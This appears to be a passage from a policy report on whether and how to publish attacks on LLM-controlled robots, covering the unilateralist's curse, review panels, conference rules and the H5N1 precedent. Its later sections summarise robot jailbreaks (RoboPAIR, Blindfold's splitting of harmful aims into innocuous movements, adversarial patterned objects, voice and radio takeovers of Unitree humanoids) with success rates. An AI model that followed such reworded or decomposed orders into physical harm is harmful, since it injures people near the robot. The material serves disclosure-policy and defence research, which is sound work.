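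These drawbacks are easier to justify if the withholding is temporary. Failure-First recommends that researchers reconsider their decision when a new defence appears, when robots with the flaw move closer to people, when another group publishes the same finding, or when an accident occurs that the flaw might explain. The dual-use report also allows for releasing operational detail once defences exist or after a defined embargo. The security policy rules out ever releasing it, so outsiders could never check the work, even after the danger had passed. Authors should instead state the conditions for release in the original paper. For the Ladle, the team could promise to publish the 60 orders once nearly every affected arm has a working sensor, or as soon as somebody else publishes a similar list.

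## The case for review by the field instead of by each author

Coordinated disclosure, full publication and pattern-only publication all leave the final decision to the author. Supporters of review by the field think the author is badly placed to make it. Someone who has spent months breaking into a humanoid wants people to read about it, and a working attack gets more attention than a one-page warning. The same person must also estimate how much harm publication could do, usually without knowing how burglars or stalkers choose their methods. Dorzhiev apparently released the RIPA code without outside review, and Failure-First rated the danger of its own attacks. Both may have judged correctly, but an outsider would have been more likely to catch a mistake.

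### Why the least cautious group decides

The problem remains even if every author is honest and public-spirited. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which any one of several groups can take a step that affects everybody. Publication is such a step, because one laboratory can reveal what four others have kept secret.

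Suppose five laboratories independently find the same way to take over the Porter, the invented hospital robot, and that releasing the attack code would do more harm than good. Even after careful thought, each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would help. If each acts on its own conclusion, the chance that all five keep the code private is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases it. With twenty laboratories, that chance rises to 88%. In general, if N groups each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

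Bostrom and colleagues derive p from how harmful the step really is. In their model, each group's estimate equals the step's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single group goes ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of four groups does so about half the time. Releases that are only slightly harmful almost always happen, because at least one group misjudges them.

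A cautious group can partly correct for this on its own by asking whether release would still seem worthwhile if every other group with the same finding had decided against it. In one version of the model, two groups do best if each acts only when its estimate of the benefit exceeds 0.54, and with four groups the best threshold rises to 1. But a laboratory seldom knows how many others have found the same flaw, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make such calculations.

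They also suggest that the groups share their reasoning or let somebody else decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". In the Porter example, the risk of a mistake is 41% when each of the five laboratories acts alone. A majority vote would reduce it to under 1%, because at least three laboratories would have to make the same mistake. Leaving the decision to one laboratory chosen at random would reduce it to 10%.

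Review would create the opposite problem if any one reviewer could block a paper. If each of five reviewers independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful finding harmful, they would block 41% of useful findings. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and cite the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Reviewers of robot research should therefore decide by majority.

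The figures depend on the groups making independent mistakes. Robotics laboratories train their students in similar ways and read the same papers, so they may all underestimate the same danger, in which case a vote would not help. Another objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved matters in the past, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that strong pressure to conform once kept dissent below a healthy level. They think this pressure has weakened in science, where honours go to whoever publishes first.

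Robot security researchers face different pressures. A professor with a permanent job and no dispute with a manufacturer has good reason to publish early, and closely resembles the case that Bostrom and colleagues describe. An independent researcher who has received a lawyer's letter may already be too cautious. The argument for outside review is much stronger for the professor than for the independent researcher.

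### Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap

Righetti and Boulanin published the most developed proposal for robotics online in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine in December 2025. They want roboticists to adopt four practices.

The first is education. Most engineering students never learn that others could misuse their work, so Righetti and Boulanin propose teaching dual-use risk and cybersecurity in core robotics courses, for example while a class designs a robot for a particular job. Universities could do this without waiting for a national or international agreement.

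They would also reward risk assessment. Funding agencies could require it, and journals could review a serious assessment as a scientific contribution in its own right. Prizes would be easier to introduce because they don't require consensus across the field.

The third practice, moderation of high-risk material, would take some decisions away from authors. Conferences, journals and preprint servers could screen papers before release, as bioRxiv and medRxiv do for biology and medicine. Code repositories could ask users to verify their identity and state their purpose, as synthetic DNA companies do with their customers. Professional societies would define the risk levels. Low-risk work would face no screening, medium-risk work would face some, and high-risk work would need further precautions. Mainstream venues would refuse work in a fourth category, "unacceptable". A committee would also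 record real cases of misuse, so that the levels could eventually be based on evidence.

Finally, the field would agree on red lines, meaning uses of robots that it rejects altogether. There is one narrow precedent, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), an open letter that Open Robotics wrote and signed with Boston Dynamics, Unitree and three other robot companies. The letter covers putting weapons on robots, but gives no guidance to a researcher who has found how a stranger could take control of an unarmed robot.

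### Scoring a release

For an individual decision, Righetti and Boulanin start with the likelihood of misuse and the severity of its consequences. Likelihood depends partly on what the author releases and to whom. A tested software package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper, and even an expert may be unable to use undocumented code. They illustrate the next step with a 3×3 matrix, a common tool in risk management, in which the assessor scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores.

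| Likelihood of misuse | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
| Medium (2) | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| High (3) | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

The assessor can then accept the risk, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or transfer it by alerting colleagues or a government. Righetti and Boulanin add that the assessor should weigh the risk against the benefits of openness and consult people with different interests.

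The key printed with the matrix contradicts its cells. The key lists a score of 3 as low risk, which may need no action, and 6 as both medium and high, so four of the nine cells are ambiguous. One of them is for attacks that are unlikely but could kill somebody, a common kind of finding in robot security. Multiplication also gives such an attack the same score as a frequent nuisance. A review panel could fix both problems by agreeing in advance never to class a possible death as low risk.

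The matrix is more useful for comparing versions of a paper than for rating a flaw. For example, the Porter's unprotected setup radio could let a visitor drive the robot into a patient, so severity is 3 whatever the author writes. Publishing a ready-made program might put likelihood at 3, for a score of 9. Publishing only the pattern might lower likelihood to 2, and perhaps to 1 once hospitals have read the warning and switched off the radio. Publishing nothing would not necessarily score lower, because hospitals would leave the radio on. These scores are guesses, but a reviewer can challenge each one more easily than an author's general assurance that the work is safe to release.

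### What carries over from weapons to failures

Righetti and Boulanin worry mainly that armed groups, criminals or hostile states will build weapons from open robotics. In a shorter version for IEEE Spectrum, they argue that harm from misuse is probably more likely in robotics than in nuclear or biological research, because a home-made robotic weapon needs far fewer resources. This claim is only about likelihood. An engineered virus could kill millions of people, far more than the several a home-made drone can kill.

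Their ranking of research areas doesn't carry over to failures. They consider drone flight software riskier than an open-source surgical robot, which makes sense if the fear is that somebody will build a weapon. For published failures, the order could easily reverse, because a flaw that let an attacker move a surgical robot during an operation would be among the most dangerous findings in the field. A panel that reviews failures should therefore ask where the vulnerable machines work and who is near them.

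Such a panel would also need to ask whether the manufacturer knows about the flaw. That question has little relevance to a review of weapons risk, but it may be the most important one for a robot flaw.

Their options between full openness and secrecy are easier to adapt. Removing problematic details from a paper is the same as publishing only the pattern. Staged release, in which an author publishes parts of the work over time and watches for misuse, resembles an embargo. Controlled access would give the full attack only to researchers who accept terms. An author can also limit what released code does, as Makris and Finisterre did with a program that only restarted a Unitree robot.

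Other options on the list suit products better than descriptions of flaws. A company can program a drone to stay out of an area, but an author can't put such a limit on a written description. Although a licence that prohibits harmful use gives the author grounds to sue, a burglar will ignore it. Differential privacy, which adds noise to data so that nobody can identify individuals, could help a researcher publish data from customers' robots, but it wouldn't make an attack any harder to repeat.

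### What conferences require

Conferences are an obvious place for the field to check how authors handle dangerous findings, because they already send papers to expert reviewers. The 2026 rules of USENIX Security, a security conference, require authors to report a flaw to the responsible party as soon as they discover it, unless they can give convincing reasons for a different timetable. The committee may reject a paper if its authors neither reported the flaw nor gave such reasons before submitting. Authors must also state whom they told and what happened, consider everyone whom publication could affect, and explain why they decided to publish. Approval from a university ethics board is not enough, because the organisers don't expect such boards to understand security research well. The organisers also remind authors that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

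The rules on code are less helpful. Authors must normally provide it when they submit the paper, but they may withhold an attack, with an explanation, until defences are in place. If they provide it, the committee will accept the paper only if the code stays public. Authors therefore have to choose between releasing and withholding the code before any reviewer has advised them. Reviewers would be more useful if authors could show them the code in confidence and decide later whether to release it.

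Robotics conferences put more emphasis on openness. CoRL, a conference on robot learning, required every 2026 paper to describe its method's limitations and failure modes, and strongly encouraged authors to include enough detail for others to reproduce their results. That is good advice for ordinary research. But the author instructions contain no rule on dual-use findings or on telling a manufacturer about a flaw. An author whose method is an attack is therefore encouraged to publish the operational details without being prompted to consider who might use them.

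The *Call for Papers* for the 2027 Robotics: Science and Systems conference has a rule against harming participants in experiments, animals and the environment, but the rule doesn't mention people whom a reader of the paper might hurt. The call also treats a failure to release promised code as an ethics violation, with no stated exception for dangerous code. Suppose a team promises to release the code for an attack and then learns that the manufacturer needs another six months to repair its robots. Withholding the code would protect the robots' owners but break the rule. The organisers would probably allow it, but they should write the exception down.

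The same conference has introduced two-stage review, which could make review much more useful. Authors will first submit a short paper that describes their method, with experiments missing or preliminary. Reviewers will then tell successful authors what to do before submitting the full version seven weeks later. The organisers want to cope with more submissions and improve the science, but reviewers could also use the process to ask whether a physical test is safe and whether the manufacturer has received a report.

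NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, offers another useful model. In recent years, its reviewers have been able to refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers, who advise the people making the final decision. The 2025 checklist for authors also included a question about safeguards for releasing models and data with a high risk of misuse. A robotics conference could adopt this arrangement with fairly little extra work, because the ethics reviewers would read only flagged papers.

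### The H5N1 papers

The best-known precedent for reviewing a dangerous result before publication comes from biology. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in the United States each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets in flu research because flu affects them much as it affects people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature.

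In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. The board could not stop publication, but the journals waited.

The board wanted flu researchers and health officials to receive the missing details privately, since they might need the information to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. But no system existed for deciding who should receive the details or sending them. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to build such a system quickly.

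The board examined revised papers at the end of March and changed its advice. Its members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died from it. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

Opponents of prior review can point out that the board delayed the papers for about half a year and that both still appeared with their methods. Supporters can answer that the revised papers described the danger more accurately, and that flu researchers, who voluntarily paused similar experiments for about a year, used part of the delay to discuss safety. On either view, the review started too late, because the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in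 September 2011.

American policy later focused on earlier stages of research. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to screen certain pathogen research they funded, and a 2014 policy gave universities a similar duty. From 2017, the US health department reviewed some of the riskiest proposals before funding them. A policy issued in May 2024 was due to combine these rules on 6 May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

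A robotics panel can't sensibly advise authors to withhold details unless it has already arranged who will receive them. The case for a long delay is weaker in robotics than it was for H5N1, because a virus can spread around the world from one release and no manufacturer can switch it off. Most robot attacks threaten people near particular machines, whose owners may be able to protect themselves on the day they hear about the flaw.

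### Capture, delay and academic freedom

A manufacturer could use a review process to suppress embarrassing findings. Righetti and Boulanin raise the related concern that laboratories, companies or governments might use screening as an excuse to close off their own research. Robotics is a small field in which many academics buy robots from the same few companies, accept their money or hope to work for them. A panel of such people might hesitate to approve a paper that called a popular humanoid unsafe, even if none of them acted dishonestly.

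Ordinary conflict rules may not prevent this. USENIX Security lists only conflicts involving a reviewer's ties to the authors or their funders, which leaves out an employee of the company whose robot the authors attacked. A panel for robot failures should exclude people with ties to that company or its competitors, though it can still ask the company's engineers factual questions. Publishing reviewers' names may also help, though it may discourage reviewers who fear a manufacturer from serving. Robotics: Science and Systems will publish the names for accepted papers in 2027.

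Delay could also do harm. If the Porter's manufacturer refuses to repair the setup radio, every week of review is another week in which hospitals leave it on. Reviewers are also busy. ICRA, the largest robotics conference, received a record 5,088 submissions for 2026. If one in a hundred described an attack on a robot, a panel would have about 50 papers to assess from that conference alone, which is manageable only if somebody can identify them without reading every submission. ICRA's *Final Paper Submission Instructions* make all accepted papers subject to screening for AI-generated content before publication, so the organisers can already add a check at that stage. However, judging a robot attack takes an expert, while software can do much of the screening for AI-generated content.

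A more basic objection is academic freedom. A body that can forbid publication threatens researchers' freedom to choose their own questions and to publish results that powerful people dislike. It would also need an agreed standard, which Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge would be hard to reach. They note that states have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and remain deeply divided. Roboticists might agree that nobody should publish a ready-made program for crashing occupied vehicles, but they are less likely to agree about the Ladle, the invented kitchen robot, because the "attack" on it consists of ordinary cooking orders.

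The most awkward objection is that conference review would miss many of the important cases. Laflamme, tokay0, and Makris and Finisterre all published their findings without going through an academic conference first. Even academics can usually post a preprint while they wait for review, and USENIX Security expressly allows it. Screening by preprint servers would catch some of these cases, but anyone can still put a file on a personal website.

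### An advisory panel with a deadline

An advisory panel with a short deadline would avoid most of these problems. An author would send it the draft, the operational detail and a record of contact with the manufacturer. Three reviewers, including a security specialist and someone familiar with the setting where the robot works, would have 21 days to recommend by majority what to release. If they missed the deadline, the author could publish. The author could also reject the advice, but would have to print it with the paper and explain why. The panel should accept requests from independent researchers on the same terms and let them remain anonymous.

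The panel should never delay a basic warning. An author who knows that owners should disable a robot's Bluetooth could say so immediately, while the reviewers considered the code. The time allowed for review would run during the embargo, so review would add no delay in an ordinary case of coordinated disclosure.

Advice can't stop a determined author, but it can weaken the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the five laboratories from the earlier example, each with a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, all consult the panel. If the panel correctly advises against release and a mistaken laboratory follows that advice 80% of the time, each laboratory's chance of publishing falls to 2%, and the chance that at least one publishes falls from 41% to about 10%. The benefit would be smaller if the least cautious laboratories were the least likely to consult the panel, which seems plausible.

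A panel would also learn things that no single author knows. If two teams submit the same flaw within a month, the reviewers can tell both teams that others are finding it and that secrecy is unlikely to last. But the panel would also hold a collection of unpublished attacks, which creates a risk. The confidential Go2 report leaked during its embargo, and a panel's files would be far more attractive to a thief. The panel should delete the operational detail once it has given its advice, unless the author asks it to keep a copy for other researchers.

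A permanent public institution might be better at storing such material. Perlo and colleagues propose that governments certify embodied AI systems before public use, and suggest that a national testing laboratory, possibly within an existing AI safety institute, could check them. They do not recommend a rule for publishing attacks, but such a laboratory could keep withheld attacks, run them against new robots before certification, and publish the results without the inputs. Outsiders would then have independent evidence about a flaw even if the author never released the details.

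Two other proposals from Perlo and colleagues would also make review easier. They want robots to carry recorders that preserve sensor data from the minutes before an accident, which could show whether somebody had used a published attack. Access to the recordings would need strict limits, since they could include private homes and would attract intruders. They also ask policymakers to settle when a manufacturer is liable for failing to provide a safety update. A company that expected to pay for injuries after ignoring a private report would have a reason to repair its robots even if nobody published an exploit.

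## How much operational detail adds to the risk of physical harm

To judge a release, an author or review panel needs some idea of how much the operational detail adds to the danger the pattern has already created. Supporters of full publication usually think it adds little because a capable attacker can work out the rest, while supporters of publishing only the pattern think it adds a lot because most people who want to hurt somebody aren't capable attackers. The experiments give some support to both views, depending on the kind of detail and how well protected the robot is.

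### From a published attack to an injury

Suppose a paper shows how to make a chatbot give instructions for poisoning somebody. A malicious reader has to enter the prompt, read the answer and judge whether it is correct. They then have to obtain the poison, prepare it and get the victim to swallow it. Nothing irreversible happens until the victim swallows it, and before then a shop may refuse the sale, a relative may notice, or the reader may lose their nerve.

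Now suppose the paper shows how to make the Porter, the invented hospital robot, drive into people. The reader has to find a Porter, get an order to it and pick a moment when somebody is in its way. Once the planner accepts the order, no human has to do anything else. Failure-First points out that a person reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, whereas software turns a robot's output straight into motor commands. A speed limit, a collision sensor or a nurse reaching the stop button might still prevent the injury, but there are only a few seconds for any of them to work, and the manufacturer can't undo an injury by repairing the Porter later.

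Hamed Hassani, who worked on the robot jailbreak RoboPAIR, says in Penn ASSET Center's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that jailbreaking a robot could be "far more alarming" than jailbreaking a chatbot. He is right that a jailbroken robot can quickly turn words into harm. But anyone can copy dangerous text from a chatbot and use it anywhere, and in the worst case it could contribute to many deaths, while a hijacked Porter threatens only the people near it. As with the Ladle, the invented kitchen robot, the main concern is a remote attacker, though someone nearby might use the robot to make an injury look like the result of a malfunction.

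### What an attacker still needs

A reader with a complete description of an attack still needs access to a vulnerable robot, a body and software that match the attack, and a setting in which the movement would hurt somebody. The steps combine roughly like this:

chance of injury = reach × acceptance × completion × contact

Reach is the chance that the attacker can get an order to a vulnerable robot. Acceptance is the chance that the robot's software doesn't refuse the order, and completion is the chance that the robot carries it out. Contact is the chance that the movement hurts somebody. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

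If a robot's planner already accepts 90% of clumsily worded harmful orders, a perfect prompt can raise the overall chance of harm by at most a ninth. A program that lets a stranger command the robot from another city might raise that chance much more, because it could be almost zero without the program.

Some robots accept spoken commands from anyone close enough to be heard. Others can be taken over by anyone within radio range, as in the Bluetooth takeovers of Unitree robots that IEEE Spectrum described, and a flaw in a cloud service can expose a robot to the whole internet. The further away an attacker can be, the more people could carry out the attack and the less likely they are to be caught.

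The robot's body affects the last two steps. The Penn ASSET Center mentions a YouTuber who used a voice command to make a Thermonator, a Unitree Go2 fitted with a flamethrower, shoot flames at him. An ordinary Go2 can't burn anybody. Contact also depends on the setting, as in the earlier example of a robot pouring from a kettle.

### RoboPAIR

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues introduced RoboPAIR in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (October 2024). This automated method uses language models to write and refine prompts until a robot's planner accepts a harmful order. They adapted it from PAIR, an earlier method for chatbots, by adding information about what the target robot can do and a check that the robot could run the resulting plan.

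They tested it on three systems: Dolphins, Nvidia's language model for self-driving cars; Clearpath's wheeled Jackal, with GPT-4o as its planner; and the Go2, whose voice assistant apparently ran on GPT-3.5. For each, they chose seven harmful actions, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking a fire exit, and tried each action five times with every way of asking. The table shows how many of the 35 attempts succeeded.

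| Way of asking | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Simple rewording | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR, the chatbot method | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

RoboPAIR's perfect scores are based on a different definition of success for each system. An attack on Dolphins succeeded if the model wrote a plan that would be dangerous for a car to follow, though no car moved during the test. The Jackal had to carry out actions that served the harmful aim. The Go2 had to physically make the requested movement, which could be harmless in itself. In the "bomb delivery" task, for example, the robot carried no bomb and only walked a metre and sat down.

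Simple rewording succeeded in 101 of 105 attempts across the three systems, so RoboPAIR's carefully developed prompts could improve on only four. Robey and colleagues ask whether automated methods like theirs are necessary. A reader who knew only that rewording a refused order often works had nearly everything they needed to get these robots to comply.

Knowledge of the robot made a much bigger difference to the automated methods. PAIR succeeded in 31 of 105 attempts, and it often failed because it produced a story instead of an action or called for functions the robot didn't have. Similarly, *BadRobot* (2024) reports that few existing chatbot jailbreaks worked on robots' language models, and that those that did mostly produced text and no movement. Robey and colleagues introduced RoboPAIR's two additions together, so it is hard to tell which made up the difference, but a person giving orders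 in ordinary language evidently needed neither.

Before release, Robey and colleagues sent a draft to Nvidia, Clearpath, Unitree and leading AI companies. They then published pseudocode for the method, examples of successful prompts, and a translation of the hidden instructions Unitree gave the Go2's model. They argued that public attacks on chatbots had led to better defences, that the robots were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that attacking the Jackal or the Go2 required physical access.

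Printing the prompts probably did little harm, given the results for simple rewording. The hidden instructions were more useful to an attacker because they listed the functions the model could call. One of these let the model turn off the Go2's obstacle avoidance, so that safeguard gave little protection against a jailbroken model, which could make the robot walk into anything in its path.

Later experiments used other attacks, so they provide little evidence about whether RoboPAIR's own prompts still work. They do suggest that rewording alone has become less reliable where developers add protection. In 2026, two older attacks on robots, one of them BadRobot, succeeded less than 40% of the time on GPT-4o and other closed models with an added safeguard. The attacker had only one try, whereas RoboPAIR could revise its prompt up to ten times.

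### Blindfold

That comparison comes from *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced an attack called Blindfold. The attack expresses a harmful aim as a series of movements that each look ordinary, so a filter that searches for dangerous language has little to detect. One part of the program disguises the purpose of the series, and another uses the attacker's observations of the room to check that the robot could carry out every movement there.

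Huang and colleagues tested Blindfold with 187 harmful instructions in a simulated home. The often-quoted success rate of 93.2% against GPT-4o is the share of attempts that got past the safeguards. The team separately measured whether the simulated robot then did what the attacker wanted. They also removed parts of Blindfold to see how much each contributed. In the table, the last column is the product of the other two.

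| Version, against GPT-4o | Got past the safeguards | Completed, of those | Completed, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful order as written | 27.4% | 26.4% | 7% |
| Blindfold without the feasibility check | 88.4% | 41.9% | 37% |
| Blindfold without the disguise | 59.8% | 80.1% | 48% |
| Full Blindfold | 93.2% | 77.6% | 72% |

The full program therefore led to about ten times as many completed harmful tasks as the plain order. Fitting the plan to the room roughly doubled completion but barely changed how often the attack got past the safeguards. The same thing happened with Phi-4, a smaller open model, which completed about 46% of attempts when the plan was fitted to the room and 19% when it was not.

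The completion figures are uncertain. The paper's text gives a range of 60.3% to 74.5% across all the models, but the figures for GPT-4o and Phi-4 in its results table both fall outside that range. The comparison between versions is more reliable than any single percentage, unless the error affected only some versions.

An earlier experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing what a reader could do with the pattern alone. Huang and colleagues split 100 harmful instructions into ordinary-looking movements by hand and gave them to a small Llama model with no added safeguard. Many more instructions got through this way than when given directly. The robot still often failed to finish, because the people who planned the movements had misjudged what it could do in that room. When the researchers added a safeguard, the share that got through fell by around 40%. Someone who knew only the pattern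 could therefore fool an unprotected model, but would have more trouble fooling a protected one and getting the robot to complete the task.

Huang and colleagues then tried 20 instructions on a real robot arm, a UFactory xArm 6 with GPT-4o as its planner. Eighteen got past the safeguards, and the arm completed 12. Ten of the 20 involved harming or touching a person, from striking the head to spraying sauce on the face, and the rest involved damaging property or invading privacy. The researchers used a toy in place of the person and water in place of dangerous liquids, but told the model that both were real. They kept the arm's built-in limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles switched on.

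These limits didn't stop the arm from clipping the toy's hair, though they may have reduced how hard it could hit. The researchers also gave the model the position of each object so that poor vision wouldn't affect the test. This was reasonable for studying the planner, but it probably made the model more likely to complete the task than it would be in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even under these conditions, 12 successes in 20 are consistent with a true success rate of about 36% to 81%.

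Blindfold carried over well to other software, getting past the safeguards more than 90% of the time in each of four simulators and more than 85% of the time with three other ways of connecting a language model to a robot. However, task completion fell noticeably in the simulator with the most complicated controls. The ability to get past safeguards seems to transfer between robots more easily than the ability to make the robot complete the task.

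More capable models also tended to complete more of the harmful tasks once the attack got past the safeguards. All the closed models in the study dated from 2024 or earlier, so the 93.2% may not apply to newer ones. A newer model could be better at recognising the danger, but it would probably also be better at finishing the plan if the attack got through.

### Objects that mislead vision-language-action models

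An attacker can also mislead a VLA by placing an object with a patterned surface in its camera's view. A computer designs the pattern to confuse the model, but a person may see only odd decoration.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one of the few tests that moved from simulation to a real robot. The researchers designed a pattern in simulation, applied it to a 3D-printed ball six centimetres across, and placed the ball near an Aloha, a two-armed laboratory robot. They tested the attack on five tasks with two VLAs, RDT and Pi0, and concluded that it worked in the physical world.

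The main result is hard to interpret. The paper states that "success rates" fell by 81.4% for RDT and 82.2% for Pi0 compared with simulation. If these are the robot's success rates at its tasks, the ball was very disruptive. If they are the attack's, the attack mostly stopped working outside the simulator, which is the opposite of what the researchers conclude. The paper also gives "transfer rates" of 79% to 84%, which could mean the attack kept about four-fifths of its simulated effect. The researchers' conclusion fits better with a disrupted robot or an attack that kept most of its effect, but nobody should quote 80% as the chance that a printed ball makes a robot dangerous.

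On any of these readings, the result measures whether the robot did its assigned task. A robot that fails to pick up a cup usually hurts nobody. A failure could hurt somebody if the cup held boiling water, or if the task was to stop before touching a patient. Making an arm strike a chosen person is harder than making it fail a task, and the test with the ball doesn't show that an attacker could do it.

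Some researchers have tried to design one pattern that works on several models, using printed patches (*When Robots Obey the Patch*, 2025) or patterned tablecloths (*RefCloth*, 2026). Such a pattern would be useful to an attacker who doesn't know which model a robot runs. But it wouldn't necessarily cause the same harm on every robot, since an error that swings a long industrial arm into a worker might only make a small desktop arm miss a block.

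### DARKNAVY's attacks on Unitree humanoids

GEEKCON (2025), a hacking contest, gave a special award to Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu of DARKNAVY, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, for remotely taking over robots through previously unknown flaws. DARKNAVY founded and organises GEEKCON, so the award isn't an independent assessment. The contest's rules forbid sharing details before the manufacturer has fixed the flaws, and its award page doesn't name the manufacturer.

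Other reports add details but are weaker sources. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) identifies the robot as a Unitree humanoid that cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200). The attackers took it over by talking to it, then used it to infect a second robot that wasn't connected to the internet, all in under three minutes. That article appeared in November, so the contest must have preceded the wave of press coverage in December. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* also reports that the attack spread between robots and places the contest in Shanghai.

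According to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, the hijacked robot then walked up to a mannequin on stage and hit it. Slashdot took this from Interesting Engineering, which credited the Chinese business news service Yicai. But Yicai's own article, *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), mentions neither a mannequin nor a second robot, though both details may be true.

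Qiao reports that Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in front of a Yicai reporter in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its own controller, then rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. Qiao doesn't mention an injury. The demonstration was terrible safety practice, because a software fault or a stumble could have made the robot hit the reporter in the face. It is still fairly strong evidence, since somebody outside the company watched an attacker make a commercial humanoid move aggressively towards a person.

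Later in December, Qu, Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented the work at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. heise's *39C3* reports that they showed a recording of a Unitree G1 throwing powerful punches at a test dummy after hearing a codeword. To do this, they had spent two weeks of intensive work bypassing the protection on the robot's control software. They also demonstrated a radio attack that took over a G1 without physical access, and a spoken attack that used the robot's language model to gain access to its whole operating system.

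The physical-access barrier that Robey and colleagues described in 2024 therefore doesn't protect every robot. The abstract of Qu's talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, claims that the spoken attack, combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, could give an attacker complete control over any Unitree robot connected to the internet. If so, the attacker could be in another country. The public demonstrations rightly didn't test this on strangers' robots.

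### Which details raise the risk most

Publishing an exploit that gives strangers access to a robot adds the most risk. This is especially true when the same code or secret setting works on every unit of a model, because readers can then attack any of them without further research. According to heise, Unitree told the researchers that it could fix the radio flaw only in the next generation of hardware. Details of that attack could therefore stay useful to attackers for as long as people keep today's G1s. The researchers estimate that there are more than 50,000 of these robots.

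A finished exploit saves an attacker more work if it was difficult to develop. DARKNAVY needed two weeks to modify the G1's control software, but its team told Yicai that it gained control of a four-legged Deep Robotics machine in an hour. Withholding the code for the Deep Robotics attack would barely slow another expert, though it would still stop most amateurs.

Code that can build an attack for a new setting adds more risk than a single successful plan, because a plan made for one kitchen is of little use in another where the kettle is on a different shelf. A program like Blindfold can make a new plan for each room, and the ablation results suggest that this adaptation matters most after the model has accepted the order. The attacker still has to observe the room and reach the robot, so the program helps a visitor or former employee more than a stranger on the internet.

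The exact input that makes a VLA fail may be worth withholding. Readers couldn't guess a computer-designed pattern from a sentence about misleading objects, but anyone with the file and a suitable printer could reproduce it. A pattern that works on many models would be the most dangerous to release. For now, this concern is based more on how such attacks work than on evidence of injury, because the physical test measured disrupted tasks rather than injuries.

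The exact wording of an attack usually adds less risk. Robey and colleagues' results show this for poorly protected planners. Steinberg and Gal (2026) found something similar in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, which studies a different attack that uses false safety warnings to stop a robot. Varied warnings were consistently more effective than the same phrase repeated, so there was no single phrase to withhold. They recommend redesigning the robot so that speech from unknown people doesn't go straight to the model that chooses its actions.

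The exact wording of a successful prompt may become more useful to attackers as safeguards improve. When almost any rewording works, a published prompt saves them only a few minutes. If a safeguard blocks most attempts, the rare prompt that gets through is much more useful, and so is the method used to find it. An author who found that simple prompts were harmless to release in 2024 shouldn't assume the same about prompts that work on a better-protected robot.

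The setting determines whether a robot's movement injures someone, but it is often the published detail that helps an attacker least. Someone who wants to hurt a particular person in a particular house already knows where the stairs are. The exception is a tested list of orders and scenes, like the one the Ladle team withheld.

This ranking is a judgement from indirect evidence, because these experiments compared attacks with one another. A direct test would give the pattern to one group of people and the full operational detail to another, then measure how many in each group could make a harmless test robot perform a forbidden movement, and how long they took. The test should include people with no security training.

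### Simulated attacks, real robots and real injuries

The largest samples come from simulation. Blindfold's 93.2% figure comes from tests of a virtual robot in a virtual home, and RoboPAIR's result for Dolphins is for a written plan. Like the RIPA trials, these results are good evidence that a model can accept a harmful instruction, but little evidence about whether someone would be injured.

Tests on real robots are smaller but provide more convincing evidence about movement. The Jackal, the xArm and the Aloha were laboratory machines. The Go2 and the Unitree humanoids were commercial products, but researchers chose when and where to attack them. In these experiments, nobody attacked a robot while it was working among people unaware of the test. Hackers have misused Ecovacs robot vacuums in their owners' homes, which shows that some people will attack robots in use, but a vacuum is much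 less able to injure someone than a humanoid.

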